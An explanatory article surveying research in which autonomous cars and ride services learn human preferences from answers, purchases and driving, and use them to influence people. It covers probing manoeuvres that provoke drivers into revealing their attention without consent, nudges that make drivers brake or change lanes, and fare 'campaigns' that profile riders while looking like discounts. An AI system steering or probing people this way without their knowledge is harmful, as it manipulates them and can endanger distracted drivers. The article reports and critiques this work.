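# Learning human preferences in shared-road driving and using them to influence human decisions

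## What is learned about drivers and riders, and how it can be used

Autonomous vehicles now share roads with cars that people drive, which researchers call mixed autonomy. Information about what people want helps these vehicles plan their way through mixed traffic and helps companies run fleets of them. This includes how much room a driver likes to keep, or what a rider would pay to arrive ten minutes sooner. Since 2016, Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Erdem Bıyık, Daniel Lazar, Ramtin Pedarsani and their colleagues have developed ways to learn these preferences from people's answers, purchases and driving, and to use them to influence what people do, for example by getting a driver to make room or a rider to take a slower road.

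In early 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 400,000 trips a week in six US metropolitan areas, according to *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026). By August, the company was in 15 US cities and still expanding, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

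### From moving obstacles to people who respond

A car's actions change what the cars around it do. Sadigh makes this basic point in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 summary of the whole line of research, using the example of a driver who has to move left when the next lane is full. The driver lets the car drift toward the line, someone in that lane notices and eases off the accelerator, and a gap opens.

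Earlier planning software mostly ignored how an autonomous car's actions affect other drivers. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's doctoral thesis (2017), lists the usual ways of forecasting another car's motion: assuming that it holds its speed, stays within some bounded disturbance, or follows one of a few known paths. Each of these forecasts stays the same whatever the autonomous car does. So when the planner considers a move toward an occupied stretch of lane, it predicts that the other car will drive straight on and the two will collide, and the autonomous car waits.

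*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) replaced the fixed forecast of the other driver's behaviour with one that depends on the car's own plan. The software predicts how the nearby driver would react to each manoeuvre it considers, and picks the one that scores best given that reaction. The resulting car merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move someone into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. The optimisation produced these moves without anyone programming them in as signals. According to the paper, they work whether or not the other driver is aware of the effect.

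Drivers almost certainly respond to how an autonomous car drives. Broaddus and colleagues analysed the runs of 50 licensed drivers who met three kinds of automated car at a simulated intersection. In one layout, when the automated car entered first, people braked near a car programmed to yield and near one trained to imitate human drivers. They accelerated behind a car that never yielded, apparently expecting it to be gone by the time they arrived.

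Excessive caution also remains a fault in self-driving cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of 78 serious crashes, found that other drivers caused most of them, but that Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always due to excessive caution. This is stronger evidence that the fault exists than that nudging other drivers would fix it. In the review's most dramatic case, a Waymo had stopped in a freeway lane, and nudging would not have helped.

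In this literature, influence means any effect on another person's decision that a system predicts and plans for, whether or not it is morally wrong. Researchers plan it at two levels. Between neighbouring cars, influence works through movement and takes seconds, as in a merge, a highway exit or a turn at an intersection. Across a road network, it affects which route people choose, usually through prices. For example, when two highways lead to the same place, most drivers pick the shorter one and clog it. If an autonomous ride service can persuade some of its riders to take the longer highway, for instance with a cheaper fare, traffic speeds up for everybody still on the shorter one.

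In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) proposed using many small lane-level moves to increase the capacity of a whole road. Autonomous cars can follow one another more closely than people follow any car, so a road holds more traffic when its autonomous cars are grouped in a platoon. Under the proposal, autonomous cars nudge human drivers aside until such platoons form. The researchers proved that the best arrangement can at most double the capacity of the worst lane assignment, and that it reaches this limit only if the cars have no length and leave no gaps within the platoon.

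### Reward functions and the softmax choice model

To predict a reaction, a system needs a stand-in for what the person wants. The usual one is a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much a person is assumed to want them. It works on features, the measurable parts of an outcome, and in most of this research it is a weighted sum:

R = w · φ

Here φ is the list of features and w is the list of their weights. For drivers, Sadigh's thesis uses the distance to the road's edge, the distance to the middle of the lane, the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, the car's heading, and its closeness to other cars. Engineers choose the features by hand, and only the weights are learned. None of these features represents a passenger's comfort, so if someone drives gently because a child is asleep in the back seat, the learned weights will show an unusual preference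 about speed instead.

*The Green Choice* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2019) models riders' preferences using two features, price and latency, which is the time a route takes. A route's score is the negative of a weighted sum of its latency and price. The ratio of the latency weight to the price weight gives the rider's value of time, the amount he or she would pay to save a minute. Declining the ride, for example to walk, has its own score.

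People do not always take the option with the best score, so the researchers add a rule for how scores turn into choices. This is the softmax choice model:

P(i) = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_k)

The probability that someone picks an option is the exponential of that option's score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' scores. Under this rule, people pick higher-scoring options more often but sometimes pick lower-scoring ones. Bıyık and colleagues take the rule from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom. Their follow-up, *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2021), uses the transport economists' name for it, the multinomial logit.

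For example, a hypothetical rider with weights of 0.1 per minute and 0.4 per dollar values time at 25 cents a minute. A fast road that takes 20 minutes and costs $6 scores −4.4, while a slow road that takes 30 minutes and costs $3 scores −4.2. The formula gives a 55% probability that the rider chooses the slow road. Lowering the slow road's fare to $1 raises its score to −3.4 and the probability to 73%.

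Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every option doesn't change the predicted choices. The overall size of the weights determines how consistent the person's choices are. If both weights are tripled, the rider's time is still worth 25 cents a minute, but the 73% becomes 95%. A system that fits this model therefore estimates both a person's trade-off and their consistency. Bıyık and colleagues found in simulation that a system can learn the trade-off in under 20 well-chosen questions, but takes longer to estimate consistency.

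The rule also has a known weakness. The odds between two options depend only on their scores, regardless of the other options available. If the same rider is offered a second slow road identical to the $1 one, the formula lowers the fast road's share from 27% to 16%, though the duplicate would hardly matter to a real rider who wanted the fast road.

The same rule applies to driving, except that the options are all the trajectories a driver could follow and an integral replaces the sum. The learning procedure looks for the weights that make the observed driving most probable. For planning, however, the 2016 method drops the noise and assumes the driver makes the single best-scoring response, which is much easier to compute. Broaddus and colleagues don't use a reward function. They regard the assumption that people optimise as idealistic, and instead fit a model that predicts the driver's acceleration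 directly from the two cars' positions over the previous few seconds. A planner could use this model for the same purposes, since it only needs a prediction of the driver's reaction.

### Passengers, customers and nearby drivers

A system may learn the preference weights of a passenger, a customer or a stranger in the next lane, and these people have quite different relationships to the system.

Researchers can learn a passenger's preferences by asking the passenger directly. A preference query asks someone to choose among two or more trajectories or routes. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, defines a query as a set of K trajectories from which the person noisily picks a favourite. Sadigh's thesis explains that researchers ask for comparisons because people have trouble demonstrating the driving they would like, and more trouble rating a manoeuvre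 from 1 to 10, but can usually tell which of two clips looks safer. One answer carries little information, at most two bits when there are four options, so much of the research concerns which question to ask next.

Bıyık and colleagues want separate weights for each rider of a ride service, since a business executive may pay to arrive early when a graduate student would rather save a few dollars. They learn these weights from each rider's past choices rather than from age, income or occupation, partly because people may not share such facts accurately. The service can therefore learn from each booking and may never have to ask the rider a question. The researchers also raise the possibility of "user-specific campaigns", in which the service would suspend its rule of equal prices and offer a particular rider special rates that "help us profile the user better" but would look to the rider like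 a discount.

The nearby driver does not use the system. For the thesis, Sadigh fitted the driver model to one person's demonstrations in a simulator, then applied it to every driver the car met. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates each driver's preference weights during the encounter. The car makes probing actions, which are movements meant to provoke a reaction that shows, for example, whether the driver is paying attention. A driver who brakes in response supplies data without being asked or having a way to decline, and the data improves someone else's ride.

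### The human model and the system's objective

A learned reward function yields a prediction: given this fare, or this nudge, the person will probably do that. What the system does with the prediction depends on a second formula, its own objective. For a car the two fit together like this:

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The state of the road is x, the car's plan is u_R, and u_H* is the driver's predicted response to that plan, based on the driver's learned reward function. The car has a separate reward function, R_R. If R_R contains a passenger's learned preferences, the car drives as the passenger likes. Adding a bonus for an empty lane ahead makes the car try to get whoever is in that lane to leave it, without any change to the driver model.

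Lazar and colleagues put a goal, such as making a human switch lanes, into the car's reward, and remark that maximising this reward can "implicitly manipulate" the human's actions. They use the word loosely. Whether such influence is wrongful manipulation depends on definitions that philosophers dispute. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues labelled their demonstrations "Make Someone Slow Down" and "Make Someone Change Lane" on a poster for the 2016 paper.

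The separation can also benefit the other driver. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that cars planning in this game-like way are becoming more aggressive, and proposes adding a courtesy term to the car's objective. An early abstract of that work, in CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Automated Vehicles a Lesson in Manners* (2017), holds the designers responsible, since the car's behaviour "exposes the incentives we provide in its cost function".

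A simulation in *The Green Choice* shows that the same rider preferences can lead to very different outcomes depending on the objective used to set fares. Human-driven cars arrived at a rate of 0.4 per second, and there were enough potential riders to add another 1.2 cars per second. Bıyık and colleagues set fares to trade off average latency against the number of people served, and varied the weight on the number served. With a low weight, average latency fell to 90 seconds, but total traffic was only 0.44 cars per second, so the fares had deterred about 97% of the riders from travelling. With a very high weight, nearly all the riders travelled, and average latency was 111 seconds.

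Both papers on pricing assume a "benevolent" service or planner and treat profit as a minimum to meet. The 2019 paper also suggests moving profit into the objective as a technical fix for runs in which profit fell short. A company could make that change without asking its riders any more questions. This makes it difficult to regard preference learning as a service to the person modelled, because a rider who chooses honestly to get better rides supplies the same numbers that a fare-setter would want.

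### Sadigh's case for influencing interactions

Sadigh's 2019 statement is the plainest account of the aim by a proponent. Sadigh argues that the autonomous driving industry either treats people as moving obstacles or assumes that automation helps societies without considering how it affects the people in them, and proposes planning those effects. Between neighbouring cars, Sadigh reports, this makes driving more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. Across the road network, prices can steer riders, and the routes of autonomous cars can lead human drivers to spread out, even though each driver is only looking for the quickest route.

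The main result is a fourfold cut in average latency in traffic simulations, from the worst selfish equilibrium to the best traffic pattern available when autonomous cars accept longer routes. In a selfish equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching route. Figures that Bıyık and colleagues give for a four-road network from the same research suggest that most of such a gain comes from moving traffic from a bad selfish equilibrium to the best one. Average latency in that network is 400 seconds in a bad selfish equilibrium, 126 in the best one, and 103 when the autonomous cars are fully altruistic, a further 18% reduction.

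Sadigh's long-term goal is a general theory of how robots and automated systems, on roads and elsewhere, change people's decisions. Engineers could use it to design those changes as well as to predict them. Sadigh wants to influence people positively, with the aims of safety, efficiency and less total delay. Few drivers would object to these aims, but the designer is left to judge when an effect is positive. Sadigh also aims for transparency, but describes no way for drivers to find out that the car ahead had slowed down to influence their driving.

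Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) state the aim more strongly in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, arguing that safe driving in uncertain traffic "demands active shaping of human behavior when ambiguity poses risks". Their planner has one term for finding out what a driver intends, another for influencing the driver, and a limit on the risk that either may create. So far they have tested it only on simulated drivers.

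## Inferring preferences from answers to questions

A system can't observe a person's reward weights directly, so it has to infer them from what the person does. It can infer them from the person's own driving, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This suits a nearby driver, whose actions the car only needs to predict, but it suits a passenger less well because people don't always want to be driven the way they drive. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) cite earlier research in which people thought they wanted a car that drove like them, but actually wanted a more defensive one.

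Comparisons avoid this problem because people judge driving they watch rather than driving themselves. Researchers can also create situations that rarely appear in recorded driving. Sadigh's example is a choice between two bad outcomes, which a driver may never face on the road but can still answer a question about.

### Updating a belief after each answer

Most of the later work builds on an algorithm that Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Each question shows a person a short traffic scene, in which another car follows a fixed path, and two trajectories that the person's own car could take through it. The person says which one they prefer. A trajectory's score is the usual weighted sum of features, with each feature added up over the whole trajectory.

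The system keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights. At the start, the belief is uniform over all sets of weights whose overall length is at most 1. The cap makes no difference to which option scores higher, since doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. After each answer, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w)

The factor P(answer | w) comes from the softmax choice model. Each answer raises the probability of the weights that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others. No answer rules out any weights completely, so later answers can correct for a careless answer.

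Suppose a ride service asks a rider to choose between two routes. Route 1 takes 20 minutes and costs $10, and route 2 takes 30 minutes and costs $6. For simplicity, the service considers only two kinds of rider. A time-valuing rider has weights of 0.2 per minute and 0.2 per dollar, so would pay $1 to save a minute. A money-valuing rider has weights of 0.05 per minute and 0.5 per dollar, so would pay 10 cents to save a minute. Route 1 costs an extra 40 cents for each minute it saves, so the time-valuing rider will tend to choose route 1 and the money-valuing rider will tend to choose route 2.

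For the time-valuing rider, route 1 scores −6 and route 2 scores −7.2, and the softmax model gives a probability of 0.77 for route 1. For the money-valuing rider, the scores are −6 and −4.5, and the probability is 0.18. If the service starts with even odds and the rider picks route 1, the probability that the rider is time-valuing becomes:

(0.5 × 0.77) / (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.81

If the rider had picked route 2, the probability would have fallen to 0.22. If the service asked the same question again and the rider picked route 1 again, the probability would rise from 0.81 to 0.95.

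With two hypotheses, the service can do this calculation exactly. With five continuous weights, as in Sadigh's driving simulator, the system would have to integrate over every combination of weights to find the constant that turns the result into proper probabilities. The algorithm avoids this with a Metropolis sampler, which takes a random walk through the possible weights and spends more time where the belief is higher. Each step needs only the ratio between the belief at two points, so the constant cancels out. The system then represents the whole belief with the sampled sets of weights, between 100 and 1,000 in later experiments.

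### Choosing the question that removes the most volume

Some answers reveal more about a rider's preferences than others. If one route were much faster and much cheaper, nearly every rider would pick it, so the answer would reveal almost nothing. Active query selection uses the current belief about the rider's preferences to find questions whose answers should reveal more.

Sadigh and colleagues measured this by volume removal. Multiplying the belief by P(answer | w), without rescaling it afterwards, shrinks its total, which starts at 1. The amount of shrinkage is the volume that the answer removes:

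volume removed = E[1 − P(answer | w)]

Here E is the average over the belief. The system can't know the answer in advance, so it picks the question with the largest guaranteed removal:

max over questions of min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

The average of P(A | w) is the probability the system assigns to answer A. In the two-rider example, the service assigns route 1 a probability of 0.48, so an answer of route 1 removes 0.52 of the volume and an answer of route 2 removes 0.48. The guaranteed removal is at most 0.5, which occurs when the system assigns both answers equal probability.

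A ride service usually offers more than two options. For *The Green Choice*, Bıyık and colleagues extended the method to any number of them, using the expected removal in place of the guaranteed one. An answer with probability P(a) removes 1 − P(a), so the expected removal is:

Σ P(a) × (1 − P(a)) = 1 − Σ P(a)²

The system estimates each P(a) by averaging over its samples. Once the constants drop out, the best question is the one that minimises:

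Σ_answers ( Σ_samples P(answer | sample) )²

A search for this minimum can get stuck in a local optimum, so the researchers ran it from 1,000 random starting points.

Sadigh tested the original two-option method on simulated drivers with known weights. It came closer to the true weights than a method that chose questions without considering what they would reveal, and closer than one that picked the best question from a fixed sample. Sadigh also proved a lower bound on how much volume the method removes by choosing one question at a time, ignoring errors from sampling and searching. For example, if it can ask three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, it removes at least 95% as much volume.

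This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a question can remove a lot of volume without teaching the system anything.

### Identical options and information gain

*Asking Easy Questions*, a 2019 paper by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, proves that a question whose options are all identical removes as much volume as any question can. The expected share of volume left after an answer is the sum of the squared answer probabilities. With K options, this sum is smallest, at 1/K, when every answer is equally likely. Identical options always meet this condition, since a person with any weights would pick each one with probability 1/K. With two options, the answer removes half the volume, but every set of weights loses the same share, so the belief is unchanged after rescaling.

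According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal works in practice because its search tends to miss this solution and settle on a local optimum that is more informative. Its questions can still be very hard to answer. In their example, a household robot could move at any speed up to 10 metres per second, and the user must choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The question splits the range in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart.

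The paper replaces volume removal with information gain, which measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights:

information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) is the system's uncertainty about what the person will choose. E[H(answer | w)] is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the person's weights, because the person finds the choice hard. The best question is one that the system can't predict but the person can answer with confidence. If the options are identical, the two terms are equal and the information is zero, the lowest possible score.

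In the two-rider example, the system's uncertainty is just under 1 bit and the riders' own uncertainty averages 0.73 bits, which leaves about 0.27 bits of information. With M samples, the general formula is:

(1/M) Σ_answers Σ_samples P(answer | sample) × log₂ [ M × P(answer | sample) / Σ_samples P(answer | sample) ]

This takes about as much computation as volume removal. The table compares the scores of three questions on the two measures, for the same pair of riders. The last question doubles the differences in time and price, so the faster route still costs 40 cents for each minute saved.

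| Question | Time-valuing rider picks the first route | Money-valuing rider picks the first route | Volume-removal sum (lower is better) | Information (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical routes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.000 | 0 bits |
| 20 min for $10, or 30 min for $6 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 2.005 | 0.27 bits |
| 20 min for $10, or 40 min for $2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 2.003 | 0.65 bits |

Volume removal ranks the question with identical routes first, but scores all three questions almost equally. Information gain scores the question with the widest gaps much higher than the others, because both riders would be surer of their answers.

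Bıyık and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. On the driving task, simulated users averaged 5.3 wrong answers when volume removal chose the questions and 3.5 when information gain did. When the users could also answer "about equal", the averages fell to 2.2 and 1.7. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four simulated tasks, with or without this extra answer. Real participants also found its questions easier.

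Measuring the information from each question in bits also provides a rule for when to stop asking. The designer sets a minimum number of bits for each question, for example to account for the person's time, and the system stops when no question is expected to provide more than its minimum. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is the best time to stop. On average, a question provides less new information after others have been answered, so if no question is worth asking now, none will be worth asking later.

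An easy question here is one that the softmax model predicts people will answer confidently, because the scores are far apart. Two manoeuvres can have very different scores and still be hard to compare if they differ in several ways at once. The paper partly addresses this by giving a lower cost to questions where one feature differs much more than the rest.

### Getting more from people and asking faster

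A choice between two options gives at most 1 bit of information, however well the system picks the options. Basu and colleagues get more information from each question by also asking for a reason. After choosing a trajectory, the person names the feature most responsible for the choice, from a list of seven that includes speed, distance to other cars and keeping to the right lane. The model assumes that people tend to name the feature with the largest weighted difference between the two trajectories, with some softmax noise. People can also say they don't know. The system predicts this response when all the features matter about equally, and accounts for it when choosing questions.

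Basu and colleagues tested in simulation whether it helps to ask for reasons as well as comparisons, using 20 different sets of true weights and up to 40 questions. Asking for reasons produced more accurate weights than comparisons alone, and the resulting driving scored better under the true weights. In a small pilot, real users' comparisons were also more consistent when they had to give a reason, possibly because the system chose trajectories that differed in only a few features.

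Asking for a ranking is another way to get more information from each question. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) found in simulation that a system learned as much from a ranking of three trajectories as from a favourite picked from five.

Their main proposal is to begin with a demonstration. Comparisons make slow progress at first, when the system's belief is spread over every set of weights, but are precise once the system has roughly the right answer. A demonstration contains more information than a comparison but is less accurate. The method therefore uses the demonstration to set the prior, giving more probability to weights under which the demonstrated trajectory scores well, and then asks for comparisons. On the simulated driving task, one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons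 alone.

This result probably overstates the benefit for passengers, because the researchers generated the demonstration by optimising for the true weights. A real passenger's demonstration would shift the belief toward the way that person drives, and the comparisons would then have to correct it. Poor demonstrations did hurt learning on a simulated robot arm, where good ones were harder to produce. Starting with three demonstrations gave worse results there than starting with one, though still better than none.

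Choosing good questions can also keep people waiting. In the driving simulation in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), each question took an average of 79 seconds to generate. Generating ten at a time cut this to about 5.5 seconds per question. The ten highest-scoring questions are often nearly identical, so the paper's most effective method starts with 200 high-scoring candidates. It finds the two that are most alike, drops the less informative one, and repeats this until ten are left. Batches also let many people answer at once. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) points out that this is difficult when every question depends on the previous answer.

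The system can't use any of the answers in a batch until the batch is finished, so it generally needs more questions in total. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the timing comparison may favour batches, because they prepared the candidate questions for the batches in advance, but they argue that choosing one question at a time would still be slower.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) applied active questioning to model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Sadigh's interactive cars use this type of control. One version of the method picks uncertain and varied pairs of trajectories from a fixed set, and the other uses the controller learned so far to generate new pairs. In numerical tests, both did better than random questions and came closer to the performance of a controller trained on a larger set of answers.

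### When a fixed weighted sum is too simple

A single weight on speed can only express that faster is always better or always worse. Engineers get around this by using a nonlinear function of speed as the feature. For example, Sadigh's thesis squares the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, so that driving too slowly and too fast both count against a trajectory. This works only if the engineer already knows the shape of the preference.

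*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, by Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, uses a Gaussian process to learn the score without a fixed formula. A Gaussian process typically assumes only that similar inputs have similar scores, and learns the shape of the function from the data. Flexible reward functions usually need a lot of data, so it is more important to choose questions carefully.

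People's preferences may also change during a drive. Someone who lets one car merge may get annoyed and block the next. A model with only one set of weights per person treats this change as noise. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, give each person several sets of weights, one for each mood, and learn how events in traffic move the person from one mood to another. The questions come in sequences. After an opening clip, the person chooses between two continuations, and the next comparison carries on from the chosen one, so an aggressive merge in one clip can affect the answer to the next. In simulation, the researchers were able to learn preferences that changed in this way.

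### What the answers leave uncertain

A question with four possible answers provides at most 2 bits of information, and only if the system considers all four equally likely and the person answers without noise. Later questions usually provide less, because the system has already learned much of what they could reveal.

In a simulation for *The Green Choice*, a system learned a rider's trade-off in under 20 well-chosen questions. Bıyık and colleagues created five simulated riders with different preferences and ran two sets of 200 questions, one chosen actively and the other at random. Each question offered four roads, with different times and prices, and the option of walking. The system learned the ratios between a rider's weights faster from the actively chosen questions than from the random ones.

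The overall scale of the weights took longer to learn. Early estimates of every weight were too high, because a few answers are easiest to explain by assuming that the rider never makes mistakes. The estimates came down only as the system saw more answers and began to treat some of them as noise. The five simulated riders chose using the same softmax rule that the system assumed, so the simulation shows that the algorithm can recover weights when they exist, but not how well the rule describes real riders.

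A car that drives for its passenger needs only the ratios, since the same trajectory is best at any scale. A ride service that sets fares also needs the scale to predict how many riders will switch roads when the price changes.

Asking more questions doesn't help to learn preferences about anything the features leave out, such as comfort. Basu, Singhal and Dragan also ask passengers for a reason, but passengers can only name a listed feature or say "I don't know". Most participants in Sadigh's study ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limits of the features and the simulator.

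Volume removal and information gain don't detect this kind of error. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) notes that both aim to reduce uncertainty about the reward function's parameters. If none of those parameters represents comfort, a system can become certain of its weights and still be wrong about what the passenger prefers.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) proposes learning the reward features themselves from comparisons. Because the most informative trajectories can look unrealistic, its method draws several sets of weights from the belief and shows the best trajectory under each, so every option makes sense for somebody.

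Sadigh's thesis also calculates how large an error in the learned reward function would let a nearby driver, acting on his or her true preferences, collide with an autonomous car that relied on the learned ones. Sadigh used 100 comparisons to see how far a person's answers departed from the learned scores, and from this chose 0.1, in units of the score, as a bound on the error. In a simulated lane change, a collision took an error of 0.11, just above the bound, but at a simulated intersection an error of 0.025, below the bound, was enough.

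## Planning a car's moves around how a driver will react

A car can't put preference queries to the driver in the next lane, so it needs a model of drivers in advance. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues built a planner around a model they had learned from recorded driving. Their method is leader–follower planning (a Stackelberg game), in which the car chooses its action by predicting the other driver's best response to it.

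### Learning a reward function from driving

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, in this case recordings of people driving. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which is given a reward function and searches for the behaviour that scores best.

Many reward functions would. If every trajectory had the same score, for example, any driving at all would be optimal. The softmax choice model narrows the field by giving each trajectory a probability:

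P(u_H | w) = exp(R_H(u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(u)) du

Here u_H is the steering and acceleration the person chose, R_H is the weighted sum of features under the weights w, and the integral covers everything the person could have done. The weights that make the recorded driving most probable must score it highly without scoring every alternative just as highly, because that would also increase the denominator. If people stay back from the car ahead when they could have closed the gap and arrived sooner, the weight on distance increases.

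The integral is too large to compute exactly, so *Courteous Autonomous Cars* uses a common shortcut. It replaces the reward function near each demonstration with a quadratic approximation and assumes that no small change would have improved the demonstration. The approximated integral then has an exact solution, but the assumption means that clumsy driving is treated as what the driver wanted.

### Predicting a response to every plan

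In a full game, the car and the driver would each reason about what the other was going to do. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives three reasons for avoiding this. The game takes too long to solve, it has many equilibria and the car wouldn't know which one the driver had in mind, and people don't make everyday decisions that way. In the simpler version, the driver treats the car's plan as fixed and makes the best response to it, without trying to influence the car in return:

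u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the state of the road and u_R is the car's plan. The car looks for the plan that maximises its own reward, R_R, given this response, so it has to solve the driver's problem for every plan it considers. It then carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes what the driver does, and plans again. In the simulations by Lazar and colleagues, each plan covered just five time steps.

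To find the best plan, the car starts with a candidate and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction improves the score. Adjusting the plan changes the score directly, and also indirectly, by changing what the driver does:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The last factor is the difficult one, because the driver's response is the result of an optimisation and has no formula to differentiate. But at the driver's best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero. If the car changes its plan slightly, the response has to shift by just enough to bring the slope back to zero, and this determines the size of the shift:

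∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The shift in the driver's response is large if the car's action strongly affects which response is best, and small if the driver would lose a lot by departing from the current one.

Suppose a car edges a distance a into the next lane and the driver there brakes by an amount b. The driver's reward is −b² − 3(a − b)², so the driver dislikes braking but dislikes a mismatch between b and a even more. The driver's best response is b = 0.75a. The car loses 1 point per unit it edges in, because it gets closer to the other car, and gains 2 points per unit the driver brakes, because a gap opens. If the car ignored the driver's response, it would score edging in at −1 per unit and stay in its lane. When it accounts for the braking, the score is −1 + 2 × 0.75 = +0.5 per unit, so it edges in.

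### Manoeuvres that nobody programmed

This calculation explains the manoeuvres of the 2016 planner. The car merges into a space that is too small because the model predicts that the driver behind will brake. It blocks two lanes because that leaves the third as the driver's best option. It backs up at a crossing because the model predicts that the other driver will go first once it is safer to do so.

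Researchers did choose some of the effects, however. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, point out that the 2016 car slowed a driver down because its reward penalised the square of the driver's speed. The researchers set that goal, and the optimiser found a manoeuvre to achieve it. Even without such a penalty, the car may cut in front of someone to reach its own goal faster if it expects the other driver to brake.

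### Moving in order to learn about the driver

The 2016 planner assumed a known reward function for the driver. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) dealt with drivers who might be either attentive or distracted. After each reaction, the car updates the probability that the driver is attentive. It uses active query selection, with manoeuvres instead of questions, to choose actions that attentive and distracted drivers would react to differently.

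At each step, the car's reward is:

r_R = H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ × r_goal

H is the entropy of the belief, so the first two terms measure how much the car's uncertainty about the driver falls. The last term covers the car's ordinary goals, including avoiding collisions, weighted by λ.

For example, suppose a car considers the driver equally likely to be attentive or distracted, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An attentive driver would brake in response to a nudge 90% of the time, and a distracted one 20% of the time. If the driver brakes, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 82%, and otherwise it falls to 11%. The nudge removes 0.4 bits of uncertainty on average. Staying in lane removes none, because both kinds of driver would carry on. If the nudge lowers the car's score on its ordinary goals by 0.3 because it brings the two cars closer together, then with λ = 1 the car gains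 0.1 overall and nudges. With λ = 2 it would lose 0.2, so it stays in lane.

In simulation, the car drifted toward a driver's lane, braked in front of a driver behind it, and inched into an intersection. It distinguished attentive drivers from distracted ones more accurately than a car that only watched, which sometimes confused the two. A small test with real participants gave the same overall result.

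An ideal planner would test a driver's reactions only when what it learned could change what it did next. Computing such a plan is intractable, so Sadigh and colleagues gave the car a reward for gaining information about the driver. The car can therefore be rewarded for testing a driver even when the information wouldn't affect its plans.

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, used an autonomous car's estimate of a driver's preferred speed to decide whether to influence the driver. In their simulation, a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second was following an autonomous car travelling at 20. After 50 seconds, the car's estimate was 19.9 if it only observed the driver and 23.6 if it alternated five seconds of observation with five seconds of probing. If the estimate is above a cutoff, such as 23, the car slows down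 in front of the driver near a wide gap in the faster lane, and the driver moves over.

### Safety as a weighted term

Both probing methods treat safety as one term in a sum, with a weight the researchers chose by experiment. The car can therefore choose a slightly more dangerous move if it yields enough information.

The information a car can gain is limited, so a large enough weight on safety will rule out any manoeuvre that the car expects to end in a collision. With two kinds of driver, for example, the car can never gain more than 1 bit. Wang and colleagues prove that their measure of information is bounded too, and rely on this when they add their safety term.

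But this only protects against collisions that the model predicts. Sadigh and colleagues created their distracted driver by reducing the learned weight on avoiding collisions. This represents a driver who cares less about hitting other cars, but a real distracted driver may care a great deal and not have seen them. The model also assumes that every driver knows the car's plan in advance, even a distracted one.

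Probing is also most dangerous with the drivers it is designed to detect, because a distracted driver may not react as the car moves closer. In the tests, the car backed off once a driver seemed distracted, but it had to start the manoeuvre to find out. The paper lists safe exploration among its unsolved problems. The 2026 planner by Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu limits the risk directly instead of weighing it against the information gained. This is a better design, but the car must still estimate the risk from a model of the driver.

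### Rearranging traffic to fit more cars on a road

Lazar and colleagues applied the 2016 planner to a whole road, where autonomous cars move human drivers aside so that they can form platoons. Their case rests on two formulas for the number of vehicles that fit in a lane of length d:

random order: d / (L + h − α²(h − s))

platooned: d / (L + h − α(h − s))

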